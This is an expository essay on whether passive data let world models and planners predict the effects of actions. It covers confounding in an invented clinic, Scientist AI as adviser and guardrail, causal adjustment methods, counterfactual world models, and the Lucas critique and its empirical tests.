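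Equal weights may also be optimistic. A prior that favours short theories could give more weight to Model B, which needs only three numbers: the share of patients treated and the recovery rates with and without treatment. Model A needs a hidden variable, severity, and seven numbers. If that makes Model A ten bits longer, it gets 1/1024 of Model B's weight. The predictor would then match its posterior perfectly but confidently give the wrong answers, 58.0% for treating everyone and 70.0% for treating no one. A planner who acted on these answers at the true clinic would treat no one and get 55%, with the same 15-point regret as a planner who took the raw recovery rates to be the treatment's effects.

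A system that had learned about more than one clinic might do much better. If its other data showed that doctors usually treat the sickest patients first, its theory of medicine would already include that mechanism and could reuse it here with few extra bits. Describing a clinic where doctors toss coins would take more bits, because it would be an exception. If this made Model B ten bits longer, the answers would be 70.0% and 55.0%, which are correct. The case for Scientist AI as a planner's adviser depends heavily on such outside evidence.

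### Calibrated uncertainty and abstention

The designers of Scientist AI would not count 64% against 62.5% as a failure, because they want its confidence to grow with the evidence, and here the evidence favours neither model. Bengio and colleagues show that if training converges to the posterior, it becomes vanishingly rare for the predictor to be confident when the posterior is not. So when the two models have equal weight, a well-trained predictor should almost never be confident that the treatment works.

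A planner could learn more by asking whether more patients would recover if the clinic treated everyone than if it treated no one. With equal weights, the answer is 50%. Bengio and colleagues describe a way of using the predictor that returns "True" for probabilities near one, "False" for those near zero and "Unknown" for the rest. Here it would return "Unknown", which is more useful than two similar averages because the planner then knows to find out more before choosing. The 2025 proposal includes a component that would suggest experiments likely to distinguish the competing theories, and people would decide whether to run them.

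This is a good reply to the objection that the predictor would mislead planners, at least when the prior is balanced. It does not show that the predictor can answer their questions, since in this case it can only report uncertainty.

The reply also relies on abstention. Bengio and colleagues write that the system should prefer not to answer when safety is critical and uncertainty is large. But the rule they formalize depends on predicted harm rather than uncertainty. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of some designated harm by at least a set amount, compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The system would probably release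 the clinic's two averages, since by the predictor's own estimate they lead the planner towards the policy with slightly more recoveries. The recommended safety margins for approximation error would not help either, because these answers contain no such error.

Keeping several causal models is more useful for vetoing actions than for choosing them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail, which could block an action if any sufficiently plausible interpretation of its safety rules marks the action as dangerous. Suppose a guardrail also blocked any action that would be harmful under a sufficiently plausible causal model. Compared with letting the doctors decide, treating no one would lead to nine fewer recoveries per 100 patients if Model A is true, and treating everyone would lead to six fewer if Model B is true. The guardrail would block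 both changes, and recovery would stay at 64% whichever model is right. This would protect patients from a harmful change but also prevent a six-point improvement in recovery.

Such a veto also requires a safe default. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a prediction is the cautious option, and note that cases where abstaining is risky need separate analysis. A new clinic, for example, has no established practice to follow if the predictor abstains.

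The safety theorem in the 2026 paper does not cover this problem. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of a chosen harm too much even behind a guardrail. But it measures that harm using the posterior, even if the posterior is wrong about the world. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. If the prior strongly favoured Model B, a guardrail at the true clinic would estimate that treating no one raises recovery from 64% to 70%, and would approve that policy. Recovery would actually fall to 55%, which is consistent with the theorem.

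## The view that it depends on the question and the assumptions

Researchers who estimate causal effects from records usually judge whether passive data are enough one question at a time. They state the question and what they will assume about how the data arose, then check whether the data and assumptions together determine the answer. Shpitser and Pearl (2008) define this check precisely in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*. The answer is determined when every causal model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data gives the same answer, but Models A and B for the clinic give different ones.

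On this view, a purely predictive model estimates what the data determine, such as how often treated patients with severe illness recover. The planner then uses the assumptions to combine these estimates and predict the result of an action.

A what-if question needs to be stated carefully. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, cite the effect of obesity on heart disease as a classic ill-defined question. People can lose weight through dieting, surgery or illness, and each may affect heart disease differently. The result of an action can also depend on what happens to other people. A vaccine does less for someone whose neighbours have all had it, so a planner who asks about vaccinating one person must also specify whether the neighbours are vaccinated.

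### Back-door adjustment

Researchers usually write their assumptions as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The diagram for the invented clinic has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Leaving out other arrows means assuming that nothing else influences both the doctors' choice and the outcome. The diagram links treatment and recovery in two ways. The direct arrow represents the effect of treatment. The other link runs backwards from treatment to severity and then forwards to recovery. It is called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into treatment.

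To find the recovery rate if the clinic treated everyone, we first split the patients by severity, s:

P(recovery | do(treat)) = Σ P(recovery | do(treat), s) × P(s | do(treat)), summed over s.

Treatment can't change how ill patients were when they arrived, so the last factor is simply P(s), the share of all patients with that severity. And among equally ill patients, the doctors' choice carries no further information about who will recover, so imposing treatment gives the same result as observing it. That leaves a formula with no do() in it:

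P(recovery | do(treat)) = Σ P(recovery | treat, s) × P(s).

This weighting gave 70% for treating everyone and 55% for treating no one when the clinic recorded severity. The 58% forecast for a treated patient uses the same recovery rates but weights them by who actually got treated, so the error comes entirely from the weights.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, give the general condition for this adjustment. A set of recorded variables is sufficient if it blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that the action affects. This condition can fail, most obviously when nobody recorded a confounder.

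A predictive model can also fail because it uses an input it should have left out. Suppose another clinic treats only its insured patients, half the patients are insured, and insurance is unrelated to severity. Comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, 70% and 55%, then gives the true gain from treatment, 15 percentage points. Now suppose the hospital sends a letter to every patient who is insured or severely ill, and the model uses the letter as an input. Uninsured patients get a letter only if they are severely ill, so all the untreated patients with letters are severe, and 30% of them recover. The treated patients all get letters, and their recovery rate is still 70%. The model would therefore estimate a gain of 40 percentage points for patients with letters, when the real gain for them is about 17. This is a problem for world models because they normally use any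 input that improves the forecast, as the letter does.

### When the confounder is missing

An unrecorded confounder does not always end the matter. Suppose the original clinic has no data on severity, but its treatment works only by activating an enzyme, which the clinic does record. The enzyme becomes active in 75% of treated patients and, by itself, in 25% of untreated ones, however ill they are. The following figures are consistent with everything said about the clinic so far:

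| | Enzyme active | Recovery if active | Recovery if inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 75% | 67% | 31% |
| Untreated | 25% | 88% | 64% |

Treated patients still do worse in both columns, because more of them are severely ill. But we can now calculate the correct recovery rates in two steps, without using severity. Nothing confounds treatment and the enzyme, so treatment raises the chance of an active enzyme from 25% to 75%. The enzyme and recovery are confounded only through treatment, so we adjust for treatment, which half the patients received. Recovery would be 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 88% = 77.5% if everyone's enzyme were active, and 0.5 × 31% + 0.5 × 64% = 47.5% if no one's were. Treating everyone therefore gives a recovery rate of 0.75 × 77.5% + 0.25 × 47.5% = 70%, and treating no one gives 0.25 × 77.5% + 0.75 × 47.5% = 55%.

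This is front-door adjustment. According to Shpitser and Pearl, it requires that the action affect the outcome only through the intermediate variable, that no back-door path connect the action to that variable, and that the action block every back-door path from that variable to the outcome. If treated patients also get more attention from nurses, or severe illness suppresses the enzyme, the formula gives a wrong number with no sign of the error.

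An instrumental variable is something that changes the action but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose the clinic sends doctors a reminder about the treatment on days picked at random. On those days, the share of patients treated rises from 50% to 70%, with the same 20-point rise among severe and mild patients, and the recovery rate rises from 64% to 67%. That is three extra recoveries for every 20 extra treatments, or an effect of 15 points, which matches the true difference between 70% and 55%.

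The reminder must not change anything else about the patients' care, and its timing must be unrelated to how ill they are. Even then, the result applies only to patients whose treatment the reminder changed. If the reminder had changed doctors' decisions only about mild cases, treating an extra 20% of all patients would have raised recovery by two points, and the estimate would be 10 points, the effect on mild patients. Economists use policy shocks in much the same way. Bareinboim and Pearl treat instruments as a special case of a wider method, in which researchers randomise something they can control, such as diet, to learn about something they can't, such as cholesterol.

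### Knowing when no formula exists

With larger diagrams it is hard to see which of these methods applies, if any. Pearl's do-calculus replaces the search for a method with three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(). The first rule allows an observation to be dropped, the second allows imposing an action to be swapped for observing it, and the third allows an action to be dropped. Each rule applies only if certain variables are separated in a modified copy of the diagram. The back-door derivation used the third rule to drop the action from P(s | do(treat)) and the second to swap do(treat) for treat among patients of equal severity.

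Shpitser and Pearl prove that these rules are complete, meaning that if the effect of an action is identifiable from the diagram and unlimited observations, some sequence of the rules will remove every do(). They also give an algorithm that returns either the formula or the part of the diagram that makes a formula impossible, called a hedge. The smallest hedge, which appears in the clinic example when severity is not recorded, has an action, an outcome and a hidden common cause, with nothing recorded between the action and the outcome.

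Completeness is a strong result, but it covers only what can be derived from the diagram alone. An analyst who can also assume something about the form of the relationships, such as that all effects are linear, may be able to answer questions that the diagram leaves open. The algorithm also does not check the diagram, so if the diagram is wrong, a correctly derived formula can still give the wrong answer.

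### What observations reveal about the diagram

Causal discovery methods are used to learn the diagram from the data. With only two variables, they can't determine it without further assumptions, as in the example of treatment and recovery (Models A, B and C).

With three variables, some patterns do narrow down what could be causing what. Suppose a car's battery and its fuel level are unrelated in general, but related among cars that won't start, where a working battery means the tank is probably empty. This pattern suggests that failing to start doesn't cause either of the others. If it did, the two would normally be related across all cars. But if two variables are related in general and unrelated once we know a third, the third could be a step between them, in either direction, or a cause of both, and we can't tell which from observations alone.

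Even the informative pattern is consistent with either an arrow from battery to starting or a hidden factor that affects both. The method also has to assume that variables are unrelated only when the diagram implies it, never because two influences happen to cancel out. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that violates this assumption, in which a drug would help a quarter of patients but shows no correlation with recovery.

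Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024), in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, ask how much more an experimenter could learn. Some differences between hidden structures remain undetectable even with every possible intervention on the visible variables. But suppose an experimenter can set each variable to only one value, such as by asking people to stop smoking but never to start. That experimenter can still distinguish every structure that a more powerful one could, provided that the experiments cover all combinations of variables.

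Settling the causal assumptions is manageable when a planner has one well-studied question, because experts can draw the diagram and argue about it. But no one has drawn a diagram for everything in the millions of videos used to train a world model, and inferring one from passive footage will leave many arrows undecided.

### Sequences of actions

Planners usually ask about several actions in a row, which complicates adjustment. Suppose a doctor sets this week's dose after seeing how the patient responded to last week's. That response is a confounder for the second dose, so we need to adjust for it. But it is also part of the first dose's effect, so adjusting for it for both doses would hide some of that effect. The sequential back-door condition resolves this by treating each action separately. At every step, the history recorded up to that point must block the back-door paths from that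 step's action to later outcomes. Wang and colleagues credit their co-author James Robins with developing the methods for such problems.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the condition to recordings of several agents acting together. A model of traffic might wrongly learn that a car moves off because the car beside it does, when both drivers are responding to a green light. Ghosh assumes that the agents' hidden intentions affect the next state only through their recorded actions. One can then adjust for the other agents' actions much as the clinic adjusts for severity.

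The formula is useless if the agents always do the same thing in the same situation, because there is nothing to compare. Ghosh therefore makes the demonstrators choose actions at random a fraction σ of the time and follow the expert policy otherwise. In three simulated coordination tasks, the diagrams recovered from the data became more accurate as σ rose. Models trained on the more varied data also predicted adversarial agents much better, with errors up to a hundred times smaller in a navigation task.

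Across 1,240 trained models, more varied actions in the data led to better predictions. Models with better diagrams also predicted better overall (a rank correlation of 0.62), but this correlation disappeared among models trained with the same σ, and a network that used no diagram did as well as one that did. An ordinary predictive model could therefore benefit from varied actions without representing causes explicitly, though the diagram was still useful when agents saw only part of the scene.

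The gains did not extend beyond the training environment. When Ghosh rearranged the layout, the median error rose to 1.9 times its level on the training layout for the least varied data and 5.3 times for the most varied. Part of that contrast could arise because varied data gave smaller errors on the training layout. Random actions can also disrupt the cooperation that the model is supposed to learn, as in a narrow corridor where two agents must take turns.

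### Actions that nobody took

A planner can also reweight the logs, dividing each record's count by the probability that the behaviour policy would choose that action for that patient. In the clinic, doctors treated 80% of severe patients, so the 200 treated severe patients who recovered count as 200 / 0.8 = 250. Doctors treated 20% of mild patients, so the 90 treated mild patients who recovered count as 90 / 0.2 = 450. The estimate is therefore 700 recoveries per 1,000 patients if all were treated, or 70%, the same as with back-door adjustment.

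Now suppose the doctors had treated every severe patient and, as before, 20% of the mild ones. To estimate recovery if no one were treated, the method counts the 320 recoveries among untreated mild patients as 320 / 0.8 = 400. The records contain no untreated severe patients to reweight, so the method gives 40% when the true rate is 55%. A common variant, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients, gives 80%. A planner who compared that 80% with the correct 70% for treating everyone would stop the treatment and lower the recovery rate by 15 percentage points.

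*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that learning a policy from such logs can fail catastrophically. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) offers a partial remedy when a fixed rule made the decisions. If a hospital treats everyone with a severity score of 70 or more, patients who scored 69 and 71 are nearly alike but received different care, so comparing them reveals the effect of treatment near the cut-off. The comparison reveals little about the effect on a patient who scored 95, unless one assumes that the effect changes with the score in some known way. A neural network will still forecast how that patient would do untreated, but the forecast will come from the way the network extrapolates.

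### Replaying a single event

The questions discussed so far are interventional, and a counterfactual question can have a completely different answer. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss. You guess heads and lose. Before the toss, both guesses are equally good, so the interventional effect of choosing heads over tails is zero. But given that the coin came up tails, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

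*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) studies when a learned model can answer what-if questions about a single event, such as whether an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with treatment. The paper proves with a simple example that data on what follows each action are not enough. Let U be a random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose that one action always produces the outcome U. The other action might also produce U, or it might produce 1 − U. Either way, each action's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no amount of data on what follows each action can show which is true. Yet if the first action has just produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other.

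The training data don't determine the answer a generative model gives when it infers which random input led to the observed outcome and reuses that input for the other action. Training fixes how often each outcome follows each action, but not which random inputs lead to which outcomes, and every matching that preserves those frequencies fits the data equally well.

The paper's remedy comes from physics. Imagine a boat that steers through an unseen current. The world model predicted that the boat would end up 10 metres east, and it ended up 13 metres east. Under another heading the model predicts 4 metres. If the current pushes equally hard whichever way the boat points, the boat would have ended up at 4 + 3 = 7 metres. In general,

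estimate for the other action = observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken).

The rule needs no extra training and no examples of the same event under two actions. It is exact when the effects of the action and the disturbance add. Otherwise, its average squared error equals the variance, across disturbances, of the difference the action makes. Yang and colleagues also derive this error formula.

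Over short times, many physical systems come close to adding. In a simplified case, let a be the push from the action, e the push from the disturbance, and h the length of the time step:

next position = position + h·a + h·e + c·h²·a·e.

Each push moves the object by an amount proportional to h. One push changes the effect of the other only by moving the object slightly, so their joint term is of order h². The rule is wrong only in that term, so its squared error shrinks like h⁴, while the variance that the disturbance causes shrinks like h². The share of that variance left unexplained is therefore of order h². Halving the step cuts this share to about a quarter if the step is already short enough, and how short it must be depends on the system. No method with the same information can improve on this rate in the worst case.

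The paper tests the rule on simulated scenes, with world models that predict a compressed description of the next image. It measures success by R², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that a method explains. On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a reaching arm and a container of liquid), the rule raised R² from 38–46% to 86–96% with the same trained models. A reference predictor with access to the exact simulator but not the observed outcome reached about 50%. These figures rely on a component that translates image features into positions and angles, trained with labelled states. Without it, R² was 73–94%. Reaching 90–94% on a simulated underwater vehicle took sixteen times more data.

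Better answers also led to better choices. In a hindsight planning test, the system saw one event and then had to name the command that would have reached a given goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but hadn't seen the outcome. Seeing one actual outcome helped more here than knowing the average perfectly. The advantage extends to later actions only if the disturbance persists, as with a miscalibrated motor. When the disturbance was new at every step, success changed by −4 to +6 percentage points.

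The rule breaks down where the theory predicts:

- **Contacts.** When a pusher may or may not touch a block, a small disturbance can change everything. For the block's velocities, R² ranged from −44% to 6% even with exact averages from the simulator, worse than ignoring the outcome (20–39%).
- **Folded coordinates.** The cosine of a vehicle's pitch is the same whether its nose points up or down, so it conceals which way the disturbance pushed. The rule is exact for the sine of the pitch in the same simulation and worse than useless for the cosine.
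- **Disturbances that scale the command.** A worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command costs more when the command is large. R² fell to 11% or less, while the uncorrected predictor managed 41–42%.

Sometimes a planner can use counterfactuals that are wrong. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train agents by comparing what happened with what a model predicts would have happened under other actions, given the same luck. They prove that any causal model that matches the environment's interventional behaviour gives the correct training signal on average, even if it gets individual counterfactuals wrong. In the example with U and 1 − U, either version would give the correct average signal, and the choice would affect only how noisy the signal is. In a simple obstacle-jumping game, agents trained this way hit 3.8% of obstacles, against 7.9% for agents trained with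 an ordinary world model. However, results for the ordinary model varied so widely between runs that a few bad runs may explain much of the gap.

### Which assumptions passive data can check

Coverage is the easiest assumption to check, as long as the records include everything that matters to the comparison, because an analyst can count how many severe patients went untreated.

A diagram can also imply that certain variables are unrelated once others are known, and data can refute this. The clinic's three-variable diagram has no such implications, but larger ones often do. *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (2022) shows that front-door assumptions can become testable if the records contain one more suitable variable, called an "anchor". The test checks for an independence that appears only after reweighting the data. Passing it is good evidence for the assumptions,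 but by the causal hierarchy theorem some rival model always fits the same observations, so the analyst must still assume that the independence is not a coincidence.

For single events, passive data can suggest that the rule for replaying events is unsafe, but it can't confirm that the rule is safe. If outcomes are more spread out after large commands than after small ones, the disturbance probably scales the command and the rule is unsafe. Equal spreads don't show that the rule is safe, because one action could produce U and the other 1 − U. These have the same spread, yet the rule fails badly in that case. Confirming that the rule is safe requires a simulator, paired trials under a lasting disturbance, or knowledge of how the disturbance enters the system.

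The assumption that matters most to planners is that there is no hidden confounding, and the best evidence for it often comes from outside the data. In the simulated tests of the replay rule, the experimenters drew the actions at random, so they knew there was no confounder. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of an autopilot that steers using only information the world model also receives. This creates no hidden confounder either, and an engineer can check it by reading the autopilot's code. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it might leave a very similar log, so the engineer couldn't confirm from the log alone which of the two was steering.

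## Why economic forecasting models failed when policy changed

Even a correctly measured effect is useful to a planner only if it stays the same once the planner acts on it. We could safely assume this in the clinic examples, because patients' bodies respond to treatment the same way whatever rule decides who gets it. But people in an economy can find out what the government is doing and change their behaviour, so the effect may change too.

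Econometricians knew early on that relations used for forecasting could fail when policy changed. Trygve Haavelmo, in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), gave the example of a car on a flat, dry road. Tests would show exactly how its top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator, and a driver could rely on that relation, but it might fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. Jacob Marschak (1953) applied the idea to policy. Past relations are enough for forecasting while policy stays the same, but a forecaster who expects policy to change needs to know the structure behind those relations. According to Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, these early econometricians saw this as a practical problem that mattered only in some cases.

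### The large models of the 1970s

By the 1970s, economists were using large models of the US economy, such as the Wharton model and the Federal Reserve's MPS model, to forecast the economy and compare policies. They fitted the models' equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices to past data. One equation was the Phillips curve, which links higher inflation to lower unemployment. Simulations implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

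In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, published in 1976 but already discussed by economists in 1973, Robert Lucas argued that such simulations were worthless as a guide to policy. He noted that the fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed. After the oil shock of October 1973, inflation and unemployment rose together for several years, and the relationship described by the curve seemed to disappear.

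Lucas wrote the models in a general form:

y(next period) = F(y, x, θ, ε).

Here y describes the state of the economy, x contains the policy variables, such as tax rates, and ε is random noise. The numbers in θ, which economists estimate from data, measure how strongly people respond to changes such as a rise or fall in income. To compare policies, an economist feeds different values of x into the model and keeps θ fixed. But θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect in future. If a new policy changes their expectations, it changes θ as well. This problem, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any reduced-form model, meaning one that contains the relations that held under past policy but not the decisions that produced them.

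Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well, but he argued that this was no evidence of their value for comparing policies. Forecasters often re-estimated their equations, rarely used data from before 1947, and shifted an equation up or down if its recent errors all ran in one direction. These habits make sense if the equations' parameters, θ, drift over time. They keep next quarter's forecast accurate, but if the drift is a random walk, uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects has no limit. A world model can therefore have a low error in predicting the next step, which is how engineers usually judge it, and still give useless answers about a new policy.

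### Consumption, tax credits and inflation

Lucas's first example is consumer spending. Suppose people spend a fixed share of the steady income they expect in the long run, and estimate that income from what they earned in the past. An economist can then predict their spending well from a weighted sum of their current and past income. Now suppose the government announces a permanent payment of $1,000 a year to everyone. People who spend 90% of their long-run income will immediately start spending $900 more a year. The fitted equation predicts a smaller rise at first, because its weights reflect a past in which extra income might have been a windfall. With plausible weights (a discount factor of 0.95, and each year counting 0.6 times as much as the year after it), it predicts $387 of extra spending in the first year, $592 in the second and $715 in the third.

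The error fades in this case, but Lucas shows that it generally persists if the payments grow at a steady rate. If a policy makes incomes more erratic, people should rely less on any one year's income, so the weights themselves become wrong.

The second example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming each one was permanent, but governments often use them as a temporary stimulus. A 10% credit on a $100 machine shows the difference, using Lucas's figures of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for depreciation. Buying now saves $10, which is worth $11.40 a year later. By then 85% of the machine is left. If the credit is permanent, other firms can still buy new machines at a discount, which lowers the value of the used machine by $8.50. The net incentive to buy is only $2.90.

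If the credit lapses after a year, the used machine keeps its full value and the incentive is $11.40. Firms also have a reason to hold back in years without a credit, because a new one would reduce the value of anything they had just bought. If credits come after five years on average, that risk lowers the incentive in those years by $1.70. Introducing the credit therefore raises the incentive by $13.10, about 4.5 times the figure for a permanent credit. With a credit that comes and goes almost every year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas thought a more realistic delay in investment would reduce these ratios somewhat. In this example the standard method underestimates the policy's effect, so the critique does not always mean that a policy will do less than forecast.

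In the third example, sellers notice the price of their own product before they know what is happening to prices in general. A higher price might mean that customers want more of the product, which is a reason to produce more, or it might only be inflation. Sellers allow for both, so unexpected inflation raises output. The share of a surprise that they treat as real demand is

local variance / (local variance + variance of unexpected inflation),

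where local variance measures how much prices in one market vary relative to the rest. If the two variances are equal, sellers respond to half of the surprise. If policy makes unexpected inflation three times as variable as local prices, they respond to a quarter. Policy can therefore change the slope of the Phillips curve as well as its position.

### Chasing two points of output

The following economy is invented. Output rises above its normal level by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

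output gain = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For many years the central bank has aimed for 2% inflation and missed by random amounts, so people expect 2%. An economist who fits a line to the records finds that the output gain is 0.5 × inflation − 1. At 6% inflation, the line predicts a gain of two points.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Gain predicted by the line | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
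| Old policy, average year | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| First year of 6%, unannounced | 6% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Once people expect 6% | 6% | 6% | 2 | 0 |
| First year back at 2% | 2% | 6% | 0 | −2 |

The prediction is exactly right in the first year, so a planner who tested the policy for a year would find nothing wrong with the model. If the planner had announced the policy and people had believed it, there would have been no gain.

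Refitting the model does not solve the problem. Once people expect 6% inflation, new data give the line 0.5 × inflation − 3, which predicts a two-point gain at 10% inflation. If people always expect last year's inflation, a planner who keeps refitting the line and aiming for a two-point gain will raise inflation to 6%, 10% and then 14%. People would eventually notice the pattern and expect the extra four points, and raising inflation by that amount would no longer produce a gain.

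The central bank's misses were random, as in a randomized trial, so confounding did not cause this error, and half a point is the correct effect of a one-point surprise. But a standing policy of 6% inflation is a different action from a single surprise because it also changes what people expect. In every year on record, people expected 2%, so the records give no support for predicting the effect of the standing policy. More random misses around 2% would not help. Lucas drew the same distinction. He objected that the true relation changes when policy changes, not that economists had estimated the old relation badly.

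He proposed estimating how θ depends on the policy rule. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes an early attempt that kept existing models but let people's expectations respond to the simulated policy. Economists have since built structural models, which describe people's decisions explicitly. In the invented economy, passive records might be enough if they came from several similar countries where people expected inflation of 2%, 6% and 10%. The records would show the same average output in every country. However, real countries choose their inflation policies for reasons that may also affect output, so confounding would return.

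Lucas limited his solution to rules that people understand. He assumed that outsiders can predict people's responses to a policy if both agree on what the policy is, but not that people understand every new policy immediately. He thought no conceivable model could forecast the effects of an arbitrary series of unannounced decisions.

### Did changing expectations cause the 1970s errors?

Many economists accepted Lucas's logic but doubted that it explained the forecasting failures. Goutsmedt and colleagues describe several attempts to find other causes. When Lawrence Klein added a sharp rise in food or fuel prices to the Wharton model, inflation and unemployment rose together. Otto Eckstein used another large model to test seven explanations, including changes in monetary and fiscal policy, and only the energy crisis reproduced both increases. If Klein and Eckstein were right, the models failed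 mainly because they had left out energy and food.

Others checked whether the Phillips curve had changed. Alan Blinder tested equations that predict inflation from its own past values, using data from 1955 to 1987, and found no significant shift. Olivier Blanchard studied the years after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker adopted a much stricter policy. He re-estimated a Phillips curve from a model used at the Congressional Budget Office, adding one year of data at a time, and its coefficients hardly moved until at least 1982. But an equation linking short-term and long-term interest rates did shift, as Lucas would have predicted. Bennett McCallum objected to tests of this period because people may not have believed that the Federal Reserve would keep its policy strict.

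These results are weaker evidence against Lucas than they seem. By then, economists had added expected inflation to the Phillips curve, usually estimating it from past inflation. In the invented economy, if people expect inflation to match last year's, an equation that includes last year's inflation stays stable and correctly predicts no lasting gain from a 6% policy. Its stability would show that people still formed expectations the same way, but the original equation, which predicted a permanent gain, would still be wrong. In a letter to the economist Stanley Fischer, Lucas separated the question of whether unstable coefficients matter for policy from whether they caused the forecasting errors of the 1970s.

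### What later tests found

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article that a large citation index listed as citing Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence in each. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique. Many of the studies that contradicted it used a test of "super exogeneity", which looks for a time when policy clearly changed and checks whether people's behaviour changed too. A later review, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), concluded that the support for the critique disappears when models with questionable specifications are discounted.

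A model that only extrapolated from the past held up better across US policy changes than models built around people's expectations, which one might expect to be more stable. *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer 1999, revised version published 2003) compared the two kinds on data from 1966 to 1997. It split the data at known changes in Federal Reserve policy and tested whether the equations for output and inflation had shifted. For the extrapolating model, shifts as large as those observed could easily have arisen by chance (p-values of 0.19 to 0.66). A simple model with forward-looking people failed the test, with p-values below one in ten million, and a more flexible version failed at the 5% level.

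The simple model's failure came entirely from shifts in its constant terms, and the model had already fitted the data poorly. The result is therefore evidence against those particular theories of expectations, but it does not show that people ignore policy. Estrella and Fuhrer also found moderate evidence that the extrapolating model had shifted (p = 0.019) when they let the data determine the date of the break.

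A test may find no shift because it cannot detect one. Researchers can check for this by simulating an economy in which the Lucas critique is true by construction. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, did this with a model in which policy changes had large effects on people's behaviour, and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect these effects in small samples.

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002, published in 2005), Rudebusch considered Lindé's model unrealistic and based his own simulations on estimates from US data. His simulated people looked ahead to varying degrees and knew the central bank's rule. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters before the rule changed and 120 quarters after. The change was about as large as studies had found for the Federal Reserve. He then fitted an extrapolating model to the simulated data and applied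 a Chow test, which checks whether separate equations for the two periods fit significantly better than one. He ran 5,000 simulations for each combination of model and policy change. For the median combination, the test detected a shift in 6% of simulations, barely more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed.

But Rudebusch also found that the true shifts were small. The extrapolating model responded to shocks in much the same way whichever rule had generated its data. He thought this was why the test rarely detected the shifts. The result depends on how strongly output responds to interest rates. When he roughly doubled that response, the detection rate reached 45% in one case. He also had to adjust some of the estimated early rules, because they responded too weakly to inflation to keep his simulated economy stable.

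Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, simulated that kind of weak early rule, followed by a strict one. In their model the change made the economy much calmer, and the standard deviation of inflation fell by 67%. An ordinary Chow test assumes that the random errors are equally large in both periods, so a change like this makes it less able to detect shifts in the coefficients. Correcting for the change in the errors made detection much more likely:

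| Simulations | Shift found in output equation | Shift found in inflation equation |
|---|---|---|
| Rudebusch, highest rates with standard settings | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| Lubik and Surico, ordinary test | 3% | 9% |
| Lubik and Surico, corrected test | 17% | 45% |
| Lubik and Surico, corrected test, 150 quarters per period | 12% | 78% |

The improvement was smaller when the early rule was already strict enough to keep inflation expectations anchored. In that case, the detection rate for the inflation equation rose only from 10% to 23%.

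Lubik and Surico also applied both tests to US data from 1960 to 2005. The ordinary test found no shift in the equations for output or inflation, but the corrected one found shifts in both. They dated the shift to 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output, soon after Volcker's change of policy. This timing fits the critique, but other changes in the early 1980s could also have shifted the equations. In their simulations, smaller shocks alone could make the economy calmer, but they did not reproduce the shorter bursts of inflation seen in the data.

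This evidence could reflect both a small effect and weak tests. Suppose output in the invented economy also varies randomly from year to year, with a standard deviation of two points, and an economist compares 20 years under each of two policies. If expected inflation rises from 2% to 3%, the line shifts by half a point, and a standard test has only about a 12% chance of detecting it. If expected inflation rises to 6%, the line shifts by two points and the chance is about 89%, but only after 20 years of the new policy. Historical changes in policy may have been more like the first case. That would somewhat reassure a planner considering another small change, but not one considering a policy outside past experience. Rudebusch warns against extending his results that far, as do Estrella and Fuhrer.

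### People and falling cups

The critique applies to an AI world model when the model includes people who would behave differently if they knew the planner's policy. Goutsmedt and colleagues recount an example from the economist Thomas Sargent, who pointed out that football players would change how they play if the offside rule changed. A world model trained on recordings of thousands of matches might predict the flight of the ball and the positions of the defenders. If the offside rule then changed, the model would predict the defenders' positions less accurately, though it would predict the ball's flight as well as before.

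The Lucas critique does not apply to a robot predicting what will happen if it lets go of a cup. The cup falls the same way however often the robot drops cups, and whether or not it has announced that it will. Physical systems can change with use, as when a motor wears out, but wear depends on past events, which a log can record. People can also react to what they expect the planner to do next.

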